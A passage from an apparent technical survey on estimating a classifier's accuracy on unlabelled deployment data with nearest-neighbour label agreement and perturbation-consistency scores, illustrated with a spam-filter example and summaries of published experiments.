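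An embedding contains too much if it also reflects features unrelated to the label, such as the language of a message's footer. Some messages then count as nearest neighbours because they share those features. Suppose a fifth of the neighbours of B messages are A messages. Only 5% of those are spam, so the agreement on B falls from 70% to 57% and the overall estimate from 82.5% to 76%. Such neighbours usually lower the estimate for a good classifier, because their labels match its predictions less often.

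One can test for this on the reference data by removing each example in turn, finding its nearest neighbours among the others, and computing label agreement as if its label were unknown. For the spam filter, the result should be close to 90%, the accuracy measured with the real labels. A result of 84% would suggest that the neighbours are too far away or similar in the wrong respects. The test can also help in choosing k and the distance, although passing it doesn't guarantee good neighbours for deployment inputs in regions with no reference examples. Chen and Shah also recommend looking at the neighbours themselves. An advantage of the method is that a person can read the ten messages that produced a low score.

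The reference examples must not come from the classifier's training data, especially if the embedding comes from the classifier. Training pushes an example towards others with the same recorded label, even if that label is wrong. The labels around a new input are then more uniform than they would be with examples not used in training, so label agreement tends to be too high.

The usual distances are Euclidean distance and the angle between two vectors. If all vectors have length one, both give the same order of neighbours. Choosing a distance is harder for tabular data, because columns such as income in euros and age in years have no common scale. Chen and Shah note that random forests, which combine many decision trees, in effect learn a distance in which two records are close if many trees sort them into the same final group. Researchers have also used neural networks to learn distances.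 For time series, they have stretched one series to line up with the other before comparing them.

One can give closer neighbours more weight instead of counting all k equally. Saito and colleagues use weights proportional to exp(s/τ), where s is the cosine similarity of the two vectors and τ is 0.05. A neighbour with similarity 0.9 then has about 7.4 times the weight of one with 0.8. Another option is to count only neighbours within a fixed radius. Some deployment inputs will then have no neighbours, and their share is worth reporting because the reference labels provide little information about them.

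### The cost of the search

Comparing every deployment input with every reference example is simple and often fast enough. With 10,000 deployment inputs, 100,000 reference examples and 500 dimensions, it takes 500 billion multiplications, which current hardware can do in seconds.

For larger collections, a search tree avoids most of the comparisons. Portier and colleagues use a k-d tree, which splits the space along one coordinate at a time. Building it takes time proportional to n log n, and finding the neighbours of the whole batch takes time proportional to k m log n. This works well in a few dimensions, but in hundreds a search has to visit most of the tree, so systems with large embeddings use approximate searches. Locality-sensitive hashing, one method that Chen and Shah describe, assigns vectors to buckets so that nearby vectors probably share a bucket, then searches only the matching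 buckets. It sometimes returns a close example instead of the nearest one, but this rarely matters here because the two are likely to have similar label probabilities.

Perturbation consistency requires no search, but it does require r additional predictions for every input. For a large neural network, those predictions can take more computation than finding neighbours.

### Majority votes and the result of Cover and Hart

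The majority vote in vote agreement is the k-nearest-neighbour classifier. Chen and Shah trace the idea to Alhazen's *Book of Optics* from the early 11th century, and its mathematical analysis to two reports by Fix and Hodges from 1951 and 1952. In 1967, Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed that the simplest version, which copies the label of the single nearest example, has an error at most twice the lowest any classifier can achieve, given unlimited data.

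For two classes the proof is short. Let η be the probability that an input is spam. If the nearest example is close enough, its label is an independent draw with the same probability η. The two labels differ if one is spam and the other isn't, which happens with probability

η(1 − η) + (1 − η)η = 2η(1 − η).

The average of this over all inputs is the error of the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier. The best possible classifier always picks the likelier class and is wrong with probability r, the smaller of η and 1 − η. Its average error R is called the Bayes error. Since 2η(1 − η) equals 2r(1 − r), and r is at most one half, the neighbour's error on each input is at least r. On average it is 2R minus twice the average of r². The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so

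R ≤ error of the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier ≤ 2R(1 − R).

In the spam example, r is 5% for A messages and 30% for B messages. The Bayes error is 17.5%, the 1-nearest-neighbour error is 25.75%, and the upper bound is 28.9%.

The factor of two also holds for more than two classes, as *Maximum Margin Multiclass Nearest Neighbors* proves. For a given input, the labels differ with probability Σ ηⱼ(1 − ηⱼ), where ηⱼ is the probability of class j. The term for the most likely class is at most the Bayes error for that input. The other terms also sum to at most that error, so the total is at most twice the Bayes error.

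Cover and Hart assumed that the probabilities vary continuously almost everywhere, and Stone removed this assumption in 1977 for ordinary Euclidean distance. The guarantee can fail for other distances. *Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension* (2025) identifies the complete metric spaces in which it holds under every distribution. These are the spaces where, whenever the input fully determines the label, the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier's error goes to zero as data accumulate.

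A larger k makes the vote a better classifier. The following table shows how this affects the two agreement scores for the original spam filter, whose true accuracy is 82.5%.

| k | Error of the vote as a classifier | Label agreement | Vote agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.75% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| 3 | 22.1% | 82.5% | 88.8% |
| 11 | 19.1% | 82.5% | 96.1% |
| 101 | 17.5% | 82.5% | 100% |

The vote becomes less useful for evaluating this filter as it gets better at predicting labels. A single neighbour's label is spam as often as the true label is, so it differs from the filter's prediction as often as the true label does. Voting removes the randomness in individual labels, which also removes the disagreements that reflect the filter's errors.

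The difference between vote agreement and accuracy is never larger than the vote's error rate. An email contributes to the difference only if the filter is right and disagrees with the vote, or is wrong and agrees with it, and in both cases the vote is wrong. In the spam example, the difference equals the vote's error rate, 17.5 points. For a task such as reading clearly written digits, where a good vote is almost always right, agreement and accuracy would be nearly equal.

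The vote is preferable in one situation, when the true class is always clear from the input but some reference labels were recorded incorrectly at random. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier has a label agreement of only 95%. In a vote among 11 neighbours, the correct labels outvote nearly all the errors, so the score is almost 100%. The choice between the scores therefore depends on whether neighbours' labels disagree because their true classes differ or because some were recorded incorrectly, and the labels alone aren't enough to tell which.

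Cover and Hart's inequality can also be used in monitoring to bound the accuracy that any classifier could reach. In the spam example, the two reference examples nearest to a deployment input have different labels 25.75% of the time. Solving 2R(1 − R) ≥ 25.75% shows that the Bayes error R is at least 15.2%. So if p(y | x) hasn't changed, no classifier that uses this embedding can be more than 84.8% accurate on the batch. The filter's 82.5% is close to that limit, so retraining it on the same features would gain little.

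### When consistency implies low error

Neighbour consistency and perturbation consistency are informative only under an assumption about how the classes are arranged in space. The usual one is the cluster assumption, under which inputs in the same dense region mostly belong to the same class and the boundaries between classes run through sparse regions. A classifier that gives neighbouring inputs different predictions must then be wrong about some of them. But it can also give a whole cluster the same wrong prediction, so consistent predictions aren't necessarily correct.

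Saito and colleagues rely on this assumption to choose among models they had adapted to new, unlabelled data. They convert each input's similarities to all other inputs into weights that sum to one, then use entropy to measure how evenly the weight is spread. High entropy means that the input has many almost identical neighbours, which they take as a sign of well-formed classes. They warn that entropy also becomes very high if a model produces the same output for every input, so the model must first do well on labelled data.

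Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Model Generalization in Vicinity*, correct a model's confidence on each deployment input by replacing it with a weighted average over similar inputs with the same predicted class. In one of their examples, a model was 99.1% confident in a wrong prediction, and the average over its neighbours was 0.431. Another model classified the same image correctly with only 24.5% confidence, and its neighbourhood average was 0.839. They explicitly don't assume that the neighbours' predictions are correct, only that consistent responses are more trustworthy. The method compares models on one dataset, and they report no noticeable improvement for a single model across several datasets.

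*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives precise conditions under which consistency does bound the error. It studies self-training, in which a new model is trained on the predictions, or pseudo-labels, of an older one, and aims to explain why the new model is often more accurate. The paper calls two inputs neighbours if small changes, such as cropping an image or adding slight noise, can turn both into the same input. Its main assumption is expansion. A class expands by a factor c if every sufficiently small part of it, together with that part's neighbours in the class, is at least c times as large as the part alone. No small group of inputs is then isolated from the rest of its class. The paper also assumes separation, meaning that these small changes almost never turn an input of one class into an input of another.

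One of their lemmas compares a new model with the source of its pseudo-labels. If we let both be the same classifier, it reduces to a bound for that classifier alone:

error ≤ c/(c − 1) × share of inputs whose prediction some small change can alter.

By expansion, the misclassified inputs of a class have many neighbours in the same class that the classifier gets right. A misclassified input and its correctly classified neighbour have different predictions, but small changes can turn both into the same input, so at least one of the two predictions must change along the way. A classifier with few such unstable predictions therefore can't make many mistakes.

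Wei and colleagues give an example in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points and c is 6 for parts that make up at most 16% of a class. In this example, the error is at most 1.2 times the share of unstable predictions.

The lemma requires that every input has exactly one correct class, that c is greater than 3, and that the classifier misclassifies less than a third of each class. The last condition is awkward for an accuracy estimate, because one must already know that the error isn't high to conclude that it is low. The spam filter with swapped outputs is perfectly consistent but violates this condition. Without it, Wei and colleagues can show only that a consistent classifier groups the inputs correctly, not that it assigns the right class to each group. Even for that, they have to exclude classifiers that predict some class too rarely, such as the filter that labels everything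 legitimate.

The original filter meets the condition. It is wrong on 24% of legitimate messages and 7% of spam in the first version of the deployment data, and none of its predictions are unstable. The bound would give it an error of zero instead of 17.5%. Expansion fails because the legitimate B messages are a small part of the legitimate class and have no legitimate neighbours outside kind B. The filter can therefore be wrong about all of these messages without any inconsistency.

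The bound also uses a stricter measure of consistency than the one people compute. Under the bound's measure, an input is unstable if any allowed change alters the prediction, while perturbation consistency averages over a few random changes. Suppose 2% of the allowed changes to each input alter the prediction. Perturbation consistency is then 98%, although every input is unstable. If we tried ten random changes per input, we would see the prediction change for only about 18% of the inputs.

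Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022) used ten altered copies of each input in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*. They altered images by erasing patches or applying random transformations, and text by replacing words or translating it into another language and back. Their score is the share of copies that receive the most common prediction, which can differ from the prediction for the original. If the filter calls a message legitimate but calls seven of its ten copies spam, their score is 0.7, while perturbation consistency as defined above is 0.3. They predicted accuracy by fitting a straight line to the scores and true accuracies of other models on the same test data, rather than using the score itself as the estimate. Fitting the line requires labels that a team in deployment doesn't have.

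The theory offers less support for neighbour consistency, because real examples are usually much too far apart to be neighbours by its definition. In the bell-shaped example with 100 dimensions, neighbours must be within 0.1 of each other, but two randomly drawn inputs of the same class are typically about 1.4 apart. The centres of two classes may be much closer together than that, so an input's nearest example can easily belong to the wrong class. Wei and colleagues illustrated the problem with pictures from an image generator. When they searched everything the generator could produce, they found close, correctly classified neighbours for typical misclassified pictures. The nearest pictures among 100,000 it had actually produced were much further away.

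## What experiments have found about neighbour-based scores

Researchers have tested whether neighbour-based scores can flag individual mistakes, rank models and estimate accuracy. Most of the experiments concern the first two tasks, and a score can do well on either without giving a usable accuracy estimate.

The usual measure of how well a score flags mistakes is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

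A score can have a higher AUROC but give a worse accuracy estimate, as in the spam filter example. Label agreement is about 0.95 for every A message and 0.70 for every B message in both versions of the deployment data. In the first version, label agreement has an AUROC of 0.72, and its average equals the true accuracy of 82.5%. In the second version, the AUROC rises to 0.81 because a larger share of the mistakes are B messages, which have the lower score. The average is still 82.5%, which is 15 points above the true accuracy in that version.

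### Distances to labelled examples

Jiang and colleagues introduced the Trust Score in 2018 to flag individual mistakes. It divides the distance from an input to the nearest labelled example of any other class by the distance to the nearest example of the predicted class. If the nearest spam message is 2 units away and the nearest legitimate one is 3, the prediction "spam" has a score of 1.5 and "legitimate" has 0.67. Like label agreement, the Trust Score uses recorded labels, but it has no upper limit, so its average over a batch is not an accuracy.

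In *Great Models Think Alike*, Deng, Xiong and Hooi (2023) compared the Trust Score with plain confidence and their own method. The table gives the AUROC for flagging the mistakes of a convolutional network, a common type of image classifier.

| Test images | Classes | Confidence | Trust Score | Confidence adjusted by neighbourhood agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.981 |
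| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100 | 0.884 | 0.891 | 0.910 |
| Food | 101 | 0.888 | 0.857 | 0.922 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 1,000 | 0.862 | 0.754 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 10 | 0.778 | 0.820 | 0.928 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 100 | 0.777 | 0.808 | 0.835 |
| ImageNet, sketches | 1,000 | 0.794 | 0.740 | 0.792 |

The Trust Score did better than confidence on the CIFAR images, especially the corrupted ones, but much worse on ImageNet. This may be because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so some wrong class nearly always has an example close to the input, and the ratio is near 1 for both correct and wrong predictions. With a vision transformer, a newer type of network, the Trust Score had no advantage on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images (0.922 against 0.924 for confidence).

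### Comparing neighbourhoods across embeddings

The method in the last column compares an input's neighbours in two embeddings, one from the classifier and one from a large general-purpose model such as CLIP. Deng and colleagues take the k training examples nearest to the input in the classifier's embedding and look up where each ranks in the other model's list of nearest examples. They use ranks because they can't compare the vectors directly, as the two embeddings may have different dimensions or be rotated versions of each other. An example at rank i contributes 1/log(i + 1), and they divide the sum by its highest possible value.

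Suppose k is 3. If a point's three nearest neighbours in the classifier's embedding have ranks 1, 2 and 5 in the other embedding, the agreement is 0.95. If they have ranks 10, 50 and 200, it is 0.28.

Measuring this agreement requires no labels, but combining it with confidence requires labelled validation examples to fit how much a given agreement should raise or lower the classifier's confidence. The gain was largest on corrupted CIFAR-10, where the AUROC rose from 0.778 to 0.928. On the ImageNet sketches, the AUROC did not improve for the convolutional network and rose slightly for the transformer, from 0.818 to 0.833. The second embedding probably adds more information on CIFAR-10 because a network trained only on that dataset has seen far fewer images than CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-caption pairs.

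Two of their findings also bear on the choice of embedding for label agreement. The general-purpose models that best classified a dataset from nearest neighbours' labels were also the most useful for flagging another classifier's mistakes on it. Models trained on the same data gave similar information even when their architectures differed, so a second embedding is more useful if its model was trained on different data. The number of stored examples mattered less. On the CIFAR datasets, the method outperformed competing methods with 2,000 examples, and its results levelled off at 10,000 to 20,000.

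Park, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Representation Reliability in Self-Supervised Learning Models*, tested a version that uses no labels. They trained ten embeddings with the same method but different random starting points. For each test image, they listed the 100 nearest of 5,000 reference images in each embedding, then measured the overlap between each pair of lists. Two lists that share 50 images contain 150 different images between them, so their overlap is 50/150, or 0.33.

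For example, a picture of a fox might lie close to a dog in one embedding and close to a cat in another. The distance to the nearest image is small in both embeddings, which looks reassuring, but the neighbours are different.

The task was to rank individual images by how well simple classifiers built on the embeddings classified them. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Kendall's correlation between the overlap and the quality of the predictions was between 0.17 and 0.37, so about 59% to 68% of image pairs were in the right order. These correlations are modest but all positive, whereas those for the distance to the nearest reference image ranged from −0.16 to 0.34. The overlap's correlation fell to between 0.01 and 0.16 when the embeddings came from a different image collection, which is the kind of shift where a team would most want to use it.

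### Choosing among adapted models

In 2021, Saito and colleagues proposed soft neighbourhood density, an entropy score that measures how many near-identical neighbours each unlabelled input has, judged by the classifier's output probabilities. They used it to rank versions of a classifier adapted to new, unlabelled data, which differed in their settings or in the point during training at which they were saved. They computed the density for each version and kept the one with the highest value.

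They tried this with four adaptation methods on photographs and drawings of everyday objects. Always choosing the worst candidate would have given an average accuracy of 66.4%, and always choosing the best 75.5%. Choosing by density gave 74.3%, compared with 71.1% for accuracy on the old labelled data and 71.9% for prediction confidence, also measured by an entropy. In a harder variant, where the new data contained only some of the old classes, the worst and best candidates averaged 50.7% and 67.3%. Choosing by density gave 66.0%, by accuracy on the old labelled data 62.7%, and by confidence 60.1%. On two larger datasets, density's lead over accuracy on the old labelled data was only 0.7 points.

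Choosing models by confidence sometimes gave very poor results. In one case it led to a model that was right on 35.1% of the new images, while choosing by density led to one that was right on 70.8%. Adaptation had caused many of the new images to be assigned to the wrong classes with high confidence, which broke up the groups they had formed before.

Density can also be misleading, because it can be high when a model gives every input the same output. With 1,000 inputs from ten equally common classes, a model that puts each class into one tight cluster gives every input 99 near-identical neighbours, so the density is about log 99, or 4.6. If the model instead gives all 1,000 inputs the same output, the density rises to log 999, or 6.9, although the accuracy is only 10%. Saito and colleagues found this kind of collapse hard to detect with any of the label-free scores. Density also can't serve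 as an accuracy estimate because its value depends on the number of inputs and classes as well as on the quality of the model.

### Averaging confidence over similar inputs

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested their vicinal risk proxy, which replaces the confidence of each prediction with a weighted average over similar test inputs:

smoothed confidence of input i = Σⱼ sᵢⱼ cⱼ / Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

Here cⱼ is the confidence in the prediction for input j, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity of the outputs for i and j. The sum runs over up to 150 other test images with the same predicted class. To find the similarity, the team rotates both images, runs the classifier on them, and takes the dot product of the two lists of class probabilities. The calculation uses no recorded labels.

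The previous section described a wrong prediction made with 99.1% confidence. Its four neighbours had confidences of 0.207, 0.217, 0.721 and 0.525, and similarities of 0.653, 0.766, 0.815 and 0.785, respectively. Weighting each confidence by its similarity gives an average of 0.431.

The weights matter more than the smoothing. If all images with the same predicted class had equal weight, smoothing would replace each confidence with the average for its predicted class, and the batch average would not change. Consistent with this, the rank correlation with the models' true accuracy on ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions) was 0.625 without smoothing and 0.633 with equal weights. Similarity weights raised it to about 0.73. They change the batch average because images that are highly similar to many others count for more, and this measure of similarity gives more weight to confident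 predictions.

The main task was to rank 140 models trained on ImageNet by their accuracy on several shifted test sets. For iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the task was to rank 35 models. The table gives Spearman's ρ for average confidence and for thresholded confidence, the share of predictions above a confidence cut-off fitted on labelled data.

| Test set | Average confidence | The same, smoothed | Thresholded confidence | The same, smoothed |
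|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 0.625 | 0.736 | 0.887 | 0.946 |
| ImageNet-A (unusually hard photographs) | 0.464 | 0.503 | 0.436 | 0.481 |
| ObjectNet (random backgrounds and angles) | 0.777 | 0.814 | 0.860 | 0.876 |
| ImageNet-V2 (close to the original data) | 0.501 | 0.513 | 0.990 | 0.993 |
| iWildCam | 0.445 | 0.495 | 0.526 | 0.595 |

Smoothing helped on most of the shifted sets and made no clear difference on ImageNet-V2. The choice of underlying score often mattered more than whether it was smoothed. On ImageNet-R, for example, thresholded confidence without smoothing ranked the models better than smoothed average confidence.

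The results on iWildCam were weak. No score reached a correlation of 0.6, and smoothing lowered the correlation of one of the five, a score based on rotated copies, from 0.258 to 0.180. All the iWildCam models share one architecture and may be closer to one another in accuracy than the ImageNet models are, which would make them harder to rank.

A team that monitors one classifier instead needs scores that follow its accuracy as the data change. Liu and colleagues tested whether smoothing helps with this, using two ImageNet models on 95 sets of artificially corrupted images, and found no noticeable gain. The rank correlation between average confidence and accuracy went from 0.993 to 0.994 for one model and from 0.988 to 0.990 for the other. Smoothing had little room to improve these results, because the sets cover corruptions of graded severity and plain confidence already ordered them almost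 perfectly. Liu and colleagues also give a more general reason, which is that smoothing helps to separate models that are right about a particular image from models that are wrong about it, and two different datasets have no images in common.

These correlations help in choosing an embedding, but they don't show by how many percentage points label agreement would differ from the true accuracy on real data. None of Liu et al., Deng et al., Saito et al. or Park et al. averaged label agreement over a batch and compared it with the true accuracy.

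### Scores from altered copies

Ng and colleagues ran much larger experiments in 2022, evaluating 3,222 models on more than 100 pairs of training and test domains. The models classified images, predicted star ratings from Amazon reviews, or judged whether one sentence follows from another (inference). The score was the share of ten altered copies of an input that received the most common prediction.

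They used it both to rank models and to estimate accuracy. The table compares it with the better of two variants of thresholded confidence. Each row shows the type of alteration that ranked the models best. Errors are in percentage points, and τ is Kendall's correlation among models trained on the same domain.

| Task and type of model | Error, altered copies | Error, confidence | τ, altered copies | τ, confidence |
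|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 3.97 | 4.38 | 0.750 | 0.542 |
| Reviews, small convolutional networks | 1.93 | 3.76 | 0.677 | 0.507 |
| Reviews, RoBERTa (a pre-trained language model) | 1.29 | 3.54 | 0.832 | 0.698 |
| Inference, small convolutional networks | 2.04 | 3.57 | 0.581 | 0.433 |
| Inference, RoBERTa | 1.26 | 2.21 | 0.789 | 0.570 |

The comparison favours the altered-copy score, because fitting the line that converts this score into an accuracy requires deployment labels. Thresholded confidence used only labelled data from the training domain to set its cut-off. A team without deployment labels could therefore achieve the errors in the second column but not those in the first.

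The rankings need no fitted line, so they are better evidence for the score. They still depended heavily on the type of alteration. On images, a random mix of standard transformations gave a τ of 0.750. Erasing patches gave 0.205, and flipping and cropping gave 0.202, both far below the τ for confidence. Someone without labels would have to choose the alteration without knowing which one works. A single copy per input ranked the models almost as well as 100 copies did.

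The way the team built its collection of models may also have strengthened the correlation. The team trained some of the RoBERTa models, and some of the small networks for the inference task, on partly wrong labels to get a wide enough range of accuracies. Wider gaps in accuracy make models easier to rank. The team also reports that wrong labels make a model's predictions less stable, so part of the correlation may come from this one training setting.

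The results diverged on more distant data. For RoBERTa models trained on Amazon reviews and tested on reviews of medicines, the best τ among models from all training domains was 0.816, compared with 0.436 for confidence. On inferences from clinical notes, the best values were 0.540 for RoBERTa and 0.247 for the small networks. The τ for confidence fell to 0.354 for RoBERTa and was slightly negative for the small networks.

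### Why stable predictions add little to confidence

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, asked whether altered copies are worth the extra computation. Their Decision Consistency Framework makes six slightly changed versions of each image, such as by rotating it two degrees, blurring it or adding faint noise. It then averages perturbation consistency, the share of versions that keep the original prediction, with a measure of how little the confidence changed.

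The task was to flag individual mistakes on uncorrupted test images. For the largest group of classifiers, plain confidence had an average AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.819 for the combined score, a gap of 0.057. The share of unchanged predictions alone scored 0.700. The combined score was worse on average in every family of models, although the gap narrowed to 0.016 for networks trained from start to finish on the same kind of images. The combined score also took 8 to 15 times as much computing time.

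Their explanation starts from the logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. The margin is the gap between the highest and the second-highest logit. Suppose these are 5 and 3, so that the margin is 2. A change to the image alters the prediction only if some other class catches up, for example if the top logit falls by 1 and the second rises by 1. In general, if Δ is the list of changes in all the logits, a prediction can flip only if

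margin ≤ √2 × length of Δ,

where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the example the length is √2, which is just enough.

Whether a prediction flips depends on its margin and on how far the logits move when the image is altered. The margin can be computed from the original image, so altered copies can add information only if the logits move by different amounts for correct and wrong predictions that started with the same logits.

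Kalita and Singh checked this by sorting images into ten groups of similar margin. Within each group, the size of the movement detected mistakes with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance. The predictions that flip are therefore mostly those with small margins, which confidence already ranks low. Copies were more useful for improving the confidence than for testing stability. For the networks trained from start to finish on CIFAR-10, averaging the class probabilities over slightly shifted and mirrored copies gave an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for the original confidence.

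The argument fails when something has distorted the logits. On images with added noise, the classifiers' average confidence was 38 points above their accuracy, and the combined score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. Blurring was the most useful single change, with an AUROC of 0.878 against 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so if a prediction changes afterwards, the noise probably caused the original prediction. On images that were already blurred, the combined score was about 0.04 worse than the margin.

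One has to know what kind of shift has occurred to benefit from this. Kalita and Singh trained a model to combine consistency with confidence, and the AUROC under noise rose by 0.13 when the labelled training examples had the same corruption, but by 0.002 when they came from every other family of corruptions.

Consistency also helped detect images that an attacker had altered to cause a confident mistake. At the smallest attack strength, the combined score separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence, which the attack had raised. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it by also making the wrong prediction stable, but this made the attack much less likely to succeed. At a somewhat higher attack strength, putting heavy weight on stability reduced the success rate from 98% to 6%.

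### Consistency as an estimate of accuracy

Kalita and Singh also tested consistency as a direct accuracy estimate, on CIFAR-10 images they had corrupted themselves. Thresholded confidence had a mean estimation error of 4.9 points. Replacing confidence with the combined consistency score raised the error to 12.4 points, which was worse than averaging the confidence (9.1 points).

The share of unchanged predictions can't substitute for accuracy either. The table compares the two for one of their networks, a ResNet-18, on the original test images.

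| Test images | Accuracy | Share of predictions unchanged | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (photographs) | 94.8% | 97.4% | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 86.4% | 91.2% | 4.8 |
| Intel-Scene (landscapes and streets) | 91.1% | 97.8% | 6.7 |
| OCTMNIST (scans of the retina) | 62.9% | 91.3% | 28.4 |

The two-degree rotation had no effect on the very small retina scans, but leaving it out would lower the last figure for unchanged predictions only to about 90%.

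Retraining the whole network on the scans raised its accuracy to 74.2%, and 87.7% of its predictions were still stable. A change in class frequencies explains part of the gap between stability and accuracy. Drusen, deposits under the retina, make up 8% of the training scans and a quarter of the test scans. The original network recognised only 12% of the drusen cases, and its wrong predictions for them were as stable as any others. Across the models tested on these scans, correcting for the true class frequencies closed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and the combined consistency score.

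The team then produced the same effect on purpose. It removed 98% of the bird and cat pictures from the CIFAR-10 training data and tested the network on the usual balanced test set. The network classified only 9% of the birds and cats correctly, yet 82% of its predictions for them stayed the same when the team altered the pictures slightly.

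## When nearest-neighbour agreement gives the wrong answer

### Old labels after the rule has changed

In the second version of the spam filter's deployment data, label agreement with old reference labels gives 82.5%, although the true accuracy is only 67.5%. The estimate improves only as newly labelled messages join the reference data. If s is the share of B's neighbours whose labels date from before the change, then

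label agreement = 67.5% + s × 15 points.

When half of B's neighbours have fresh labels, the estimate is 75%, still 7.5 points too high.

Suppose the change happened overnight six months ago, labels take three months to arrive, and the team keeps a year of labelled messages. Only a quarter of those messages date from after the change, so the estimate is 78.75%. Keeping only the latest three months of labels would remove the error, but it would also leave a quarter as many labels, which doubles the part of the standard deviation that comes from them. With the full year of labels, the estimate keeps falling for months after accuracy has stopped falling, so a sudden change looks like a slow decline.

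If the change is slow, label agreement lags by a steady amount instead. If the spam share of B falls by two percentage points a month and the neighbours' labels are six months old on average, label agreement is 12 points too high on B and 6 points too high on a batch that is half B.

Label agreement with the old labels can also rank models in the wrong order. In the second version of the data, a filter that calls everything legitimate is right 77.5% of the time, while the original filter is right 67.5% of the time. Label agreement is 62.5% for the first filter and 82.5% for the original, so a team that chose by label agreement would keep the less accurate filter.

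Only new labels can reveal this error. Timestamps show how old the neighbours' labels are, and a change that happened after those labels were collected would not affect the estimate.

### Slow drift that nearby examples can follow

Sometimes p(y | x) changes but close examples still have the right labels. For example, a camera's readings may rise gradually as its sensor ages. A reading that meant "coffee" in January may mean "sugar" in December, but two readings from the same week are still comparable.

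Vaquet, Vaquet and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Learning from Incrementally Drifting Data Streams*, prove a theorem about this case. They assume that each recorded input is a true signal plus an offset, that the offset depends only on the time of recording, and that the relation between the true signal and the label never changes. The offset moves by at most L per unit of time. For two inputs recorded no more than w apart, the offsets differ by at most wL, so by the triangle inequality

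distance between true signals ≤ distance between recorded inputs + wL.

If two recorded inputs from the same window are within M of each other, their true signals are within M + wL. By the theorem, the rule "inputs within M of each other have the same label" holds for recorded inputs in a window at least as often as the same rule with radius M + wL holds for the true signals.

For example, suppose the readings rise by at most 0.1 units a day and the window covers ten days. Recorded inputs within 1 unit of each other then have true signals within 2 units of each other. If the signals of coffee and sugar always differ by more than 2 units, such neighbours always share a label. This holds even if the readings drift by 36 units over a year, far more than the gap between the classes. With a window of 100 days, the true signals could differ by up to 11 units, and the guarantee would be lost.

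The theorem requires a window of recent examples with true labels, which a team without labels doesn't have. Vaquet and colleagues therefore let a classifier label its own window. The classifier predicts by a vote among the 51 nearest examples in a sliding window of fixed size. The window starts with true labels, and the classifier then adds each new input with its own prediction as the label, so the window moves with the data. In more cautious variants, the classifier adds an input only if a certainty score, based on the neighbours' labels and distances, is above a threshold.

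They tested this on two datasets. One contains light spectra of sugar and coffee in 288 bands, to which they added a realistic, growing shift in intensity. The other contains daily pressure readings from 29 sensors in a simulated water network, where water demand changes with the seasons. The task there is to identify the days with a leak.

| What the learner adds to its window | Accuracy on spectra | Accuracy on leaks |
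|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.3% | 57.5% |
| All its own predictions | 88.7% | 63.0% |
| Predictions above an automatic threshold | 88.7–90.8% | 61.4–63.3% |
| Predictions above the best threshold, chosen with hindsight | 91.7% | 66.8–68.7% |
| Only its correct predictions | 92.0% | 74.3% |
| All inputs with their true labels | 93.6% | 94.0% |

Self-labelling recovered most of the accuracy lost to drift on the spectra, but very little on the leaks. Vaquet and colleagues explain that some leaks hardly affect the pressure at any sensor because of their location, so the two classes are very close together. Water use also differs between weekdays and weekends, which doesn't fit the theorem's assumption of a slow common offset.

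Wrong labels are only part of the problem. The learner that added only its correct predictions was still almost 20 points less accurate than the learner with true labels. A likely reason is that the leaks it missed never entered its window, so it couldn't learn to recognise them. Self-labelling results also varied much more between leaks, with a standard deviation of about 15 points, compared with 3 points without updates.

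### Self-labelling after a sudden change

If the offset jumps, the theorem no longer helps. Suppose coffee readings are around 0 and sugar readings around 10, and a technician replaces the sensor, which adds 6 to every reading. Coffee readings are now around 6 and sugar readings around 16, both closer to the old sugar examples than to the old coffee examples. The learner labels everything "sugar" and adds these labels to its window. Once the old coffee examples have left the window, it can never predict "coffee" again. If the same shift had come in twelve steps of 0.5, with time for the window to refresh after each, the learner would have made no mistakes.

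A self-labelled window also makes label agreement useless as an accuracy estimate. In the sensor example, accuracy falls to 50% if both products are equally common, but label agreement is 100% because every neighbour has the label "sugar" and every prediction matches. The same happens without a jump if the spam filter labels its own reference data. All B messages eventually have the label "spam", and label agreement rises to 100% in both versions of the deployment data, because it now compares predictions with other predictions, as neighbour consistency does. A team that uses self-labelling should therefore keep its predictions separate from the recorded labels and compute label agreement only on the recorded labels.

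Vaquet and colleagues suggest combining self-labelling with a drift detector that triggers recalibration after an unexpected change. A detector without labels can detect changes in the inputs, like the one in the sensor. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025) describes one that takes a classifier's most confident predictions on new data as pseudo-labels, continues training a small auxiliary model on them, and compares how well that model fits the old and the new data. For a classifier that locates devices by radio signal strength, it detected drift with an F1 score between 0.88 and 0.94. That drift came from positions that were absent from the training data and had visibly different signals. This detector couldn't distinguish the two versions of the spam data.

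### Mistakes that a whole group shares

Neighbour consistency and perturbation consistency fail when a classifier makes the same mistake on a whole group of inputs. Suppose an update makes the spam filter call all newsletters spam. Newsletters make up 10% of the batch and other A messages make up 40%, and only 5% of the newsletters really are spam. Accuracy falls to 73.5%, but the newsletters are one another's neighbours and all get the same prediction, so neighbour consistency stays at 100%.

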